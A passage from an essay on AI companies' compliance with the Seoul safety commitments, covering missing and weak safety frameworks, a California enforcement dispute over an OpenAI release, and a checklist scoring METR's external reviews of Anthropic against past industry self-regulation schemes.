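METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks at the end of 2025, ten months after the deadline. That leaves eight of the 20 signatories without one, including Mistral, IBM and Samsung. xAI met the deadline only with a draft, which applied to future models it was not yet developing. It promised a final version within three months but missed that date and published one in August 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish a safety report, which critics called thin. Sixty British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its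 Seoul promises.

Some of the published frameworks are weak. In late 2025, researchers including Lily Stelling and Malcolm Murray scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and no company scored above 35%. The scores show how little a company needed to write to count as compliant, though they don't prove that any company broke its promise, because the Seoul text requires much less than those criteria do.

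The promise not to deploy an intolerably risky model has also weakened. OpenAI and Anthropic have loosened their frameworks to account for less careful rivals. The Seoul text makes no exception for competitors' behavior, so these changes are hard to reconcile with what the companies signed.

None of the companies is known to have paid a penalty under the commitments or been removed as a signatory. Governments did not use the Paris summit to judge who had complied, and at the 2026 summit in New Delhi companies made new voluntary promises to share data about AI use and test models in more languages.

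The commitments may have had a larger effect through legislation. Once the leading companies had published frameworks, lawmakers could require large developers to write one and follow it, as California has done since January 2026. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the new law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute would have ended there under the Seoul commitments, but the California law allows the attorney general to sue the company. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

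### A checklist, applied to METR and Anthropic

These cases suggest six questions to ask about any private scheme. The table applies them to METR's reviews of Anthropic, as they stood in December 2026, because those reviews are the best-documented arrangement of this kind in AI. A good answer scores 2, a partial one 1 and a bad one 0.

| Question | Case behind it | METR's reviews of Anthropic | Score |
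|---|---|---|---|
| Can members leave freely? | Northern & Shell left the PCC by not paying | No law makes Anthropic use METR, and Anthropic can rewrite its own policy on outside review | 0 |
| Has the scheme sanctioned anyone? | Responsible Care had expelled nobody after a decade | METR has published severe criticism, but has never rejected Anthropic's main conclusion about risk | 1 |
| Were large members among them? | The Accord's unions brought cases against two large clothing companies | Anthropic is one of the largest developers | 2 |
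| Does the scheme publish its sanctions? | The Accord named factories but not the companies that settled | METR publishes its reviews, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in one assessment | 1 |
| Do sanctions track harm? | RINA certified a factory with no fire alarms | METR's criticism grew harsher as Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker, but its reviews are not known to have delayed a release | 1 |
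| Who pays the overseer? | An industry board controlled the PCC's budget | Donors fund METR, but it relies on developers for access and free use of their models | 1 |

The total is 6 out of 12. The Accord would score about 9, with full marks for exit, sanctions and harm, and one point for each of the other criteria. A difference of one or two points means little, since another reader could easily give METR a 2 for publication or a 0 for harm.

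The individual answers are more useful than the total, and the first limits how much the others can show. If Anthropic can end the reviews whenever it likes, METR's good marks on the other questions only reflect how Anthropic has chosen to behave so far. The PCC would also have scored reasonably well on publication, until a publisher decided to leave. The clothing companies solved this problem by binding themselves for five years, before any of them knew which would end up in arbitration. Anthropic could similarly sign a contract that guarantees METR's access and right to publish for several years, with damages if Anthropic withdraws early.
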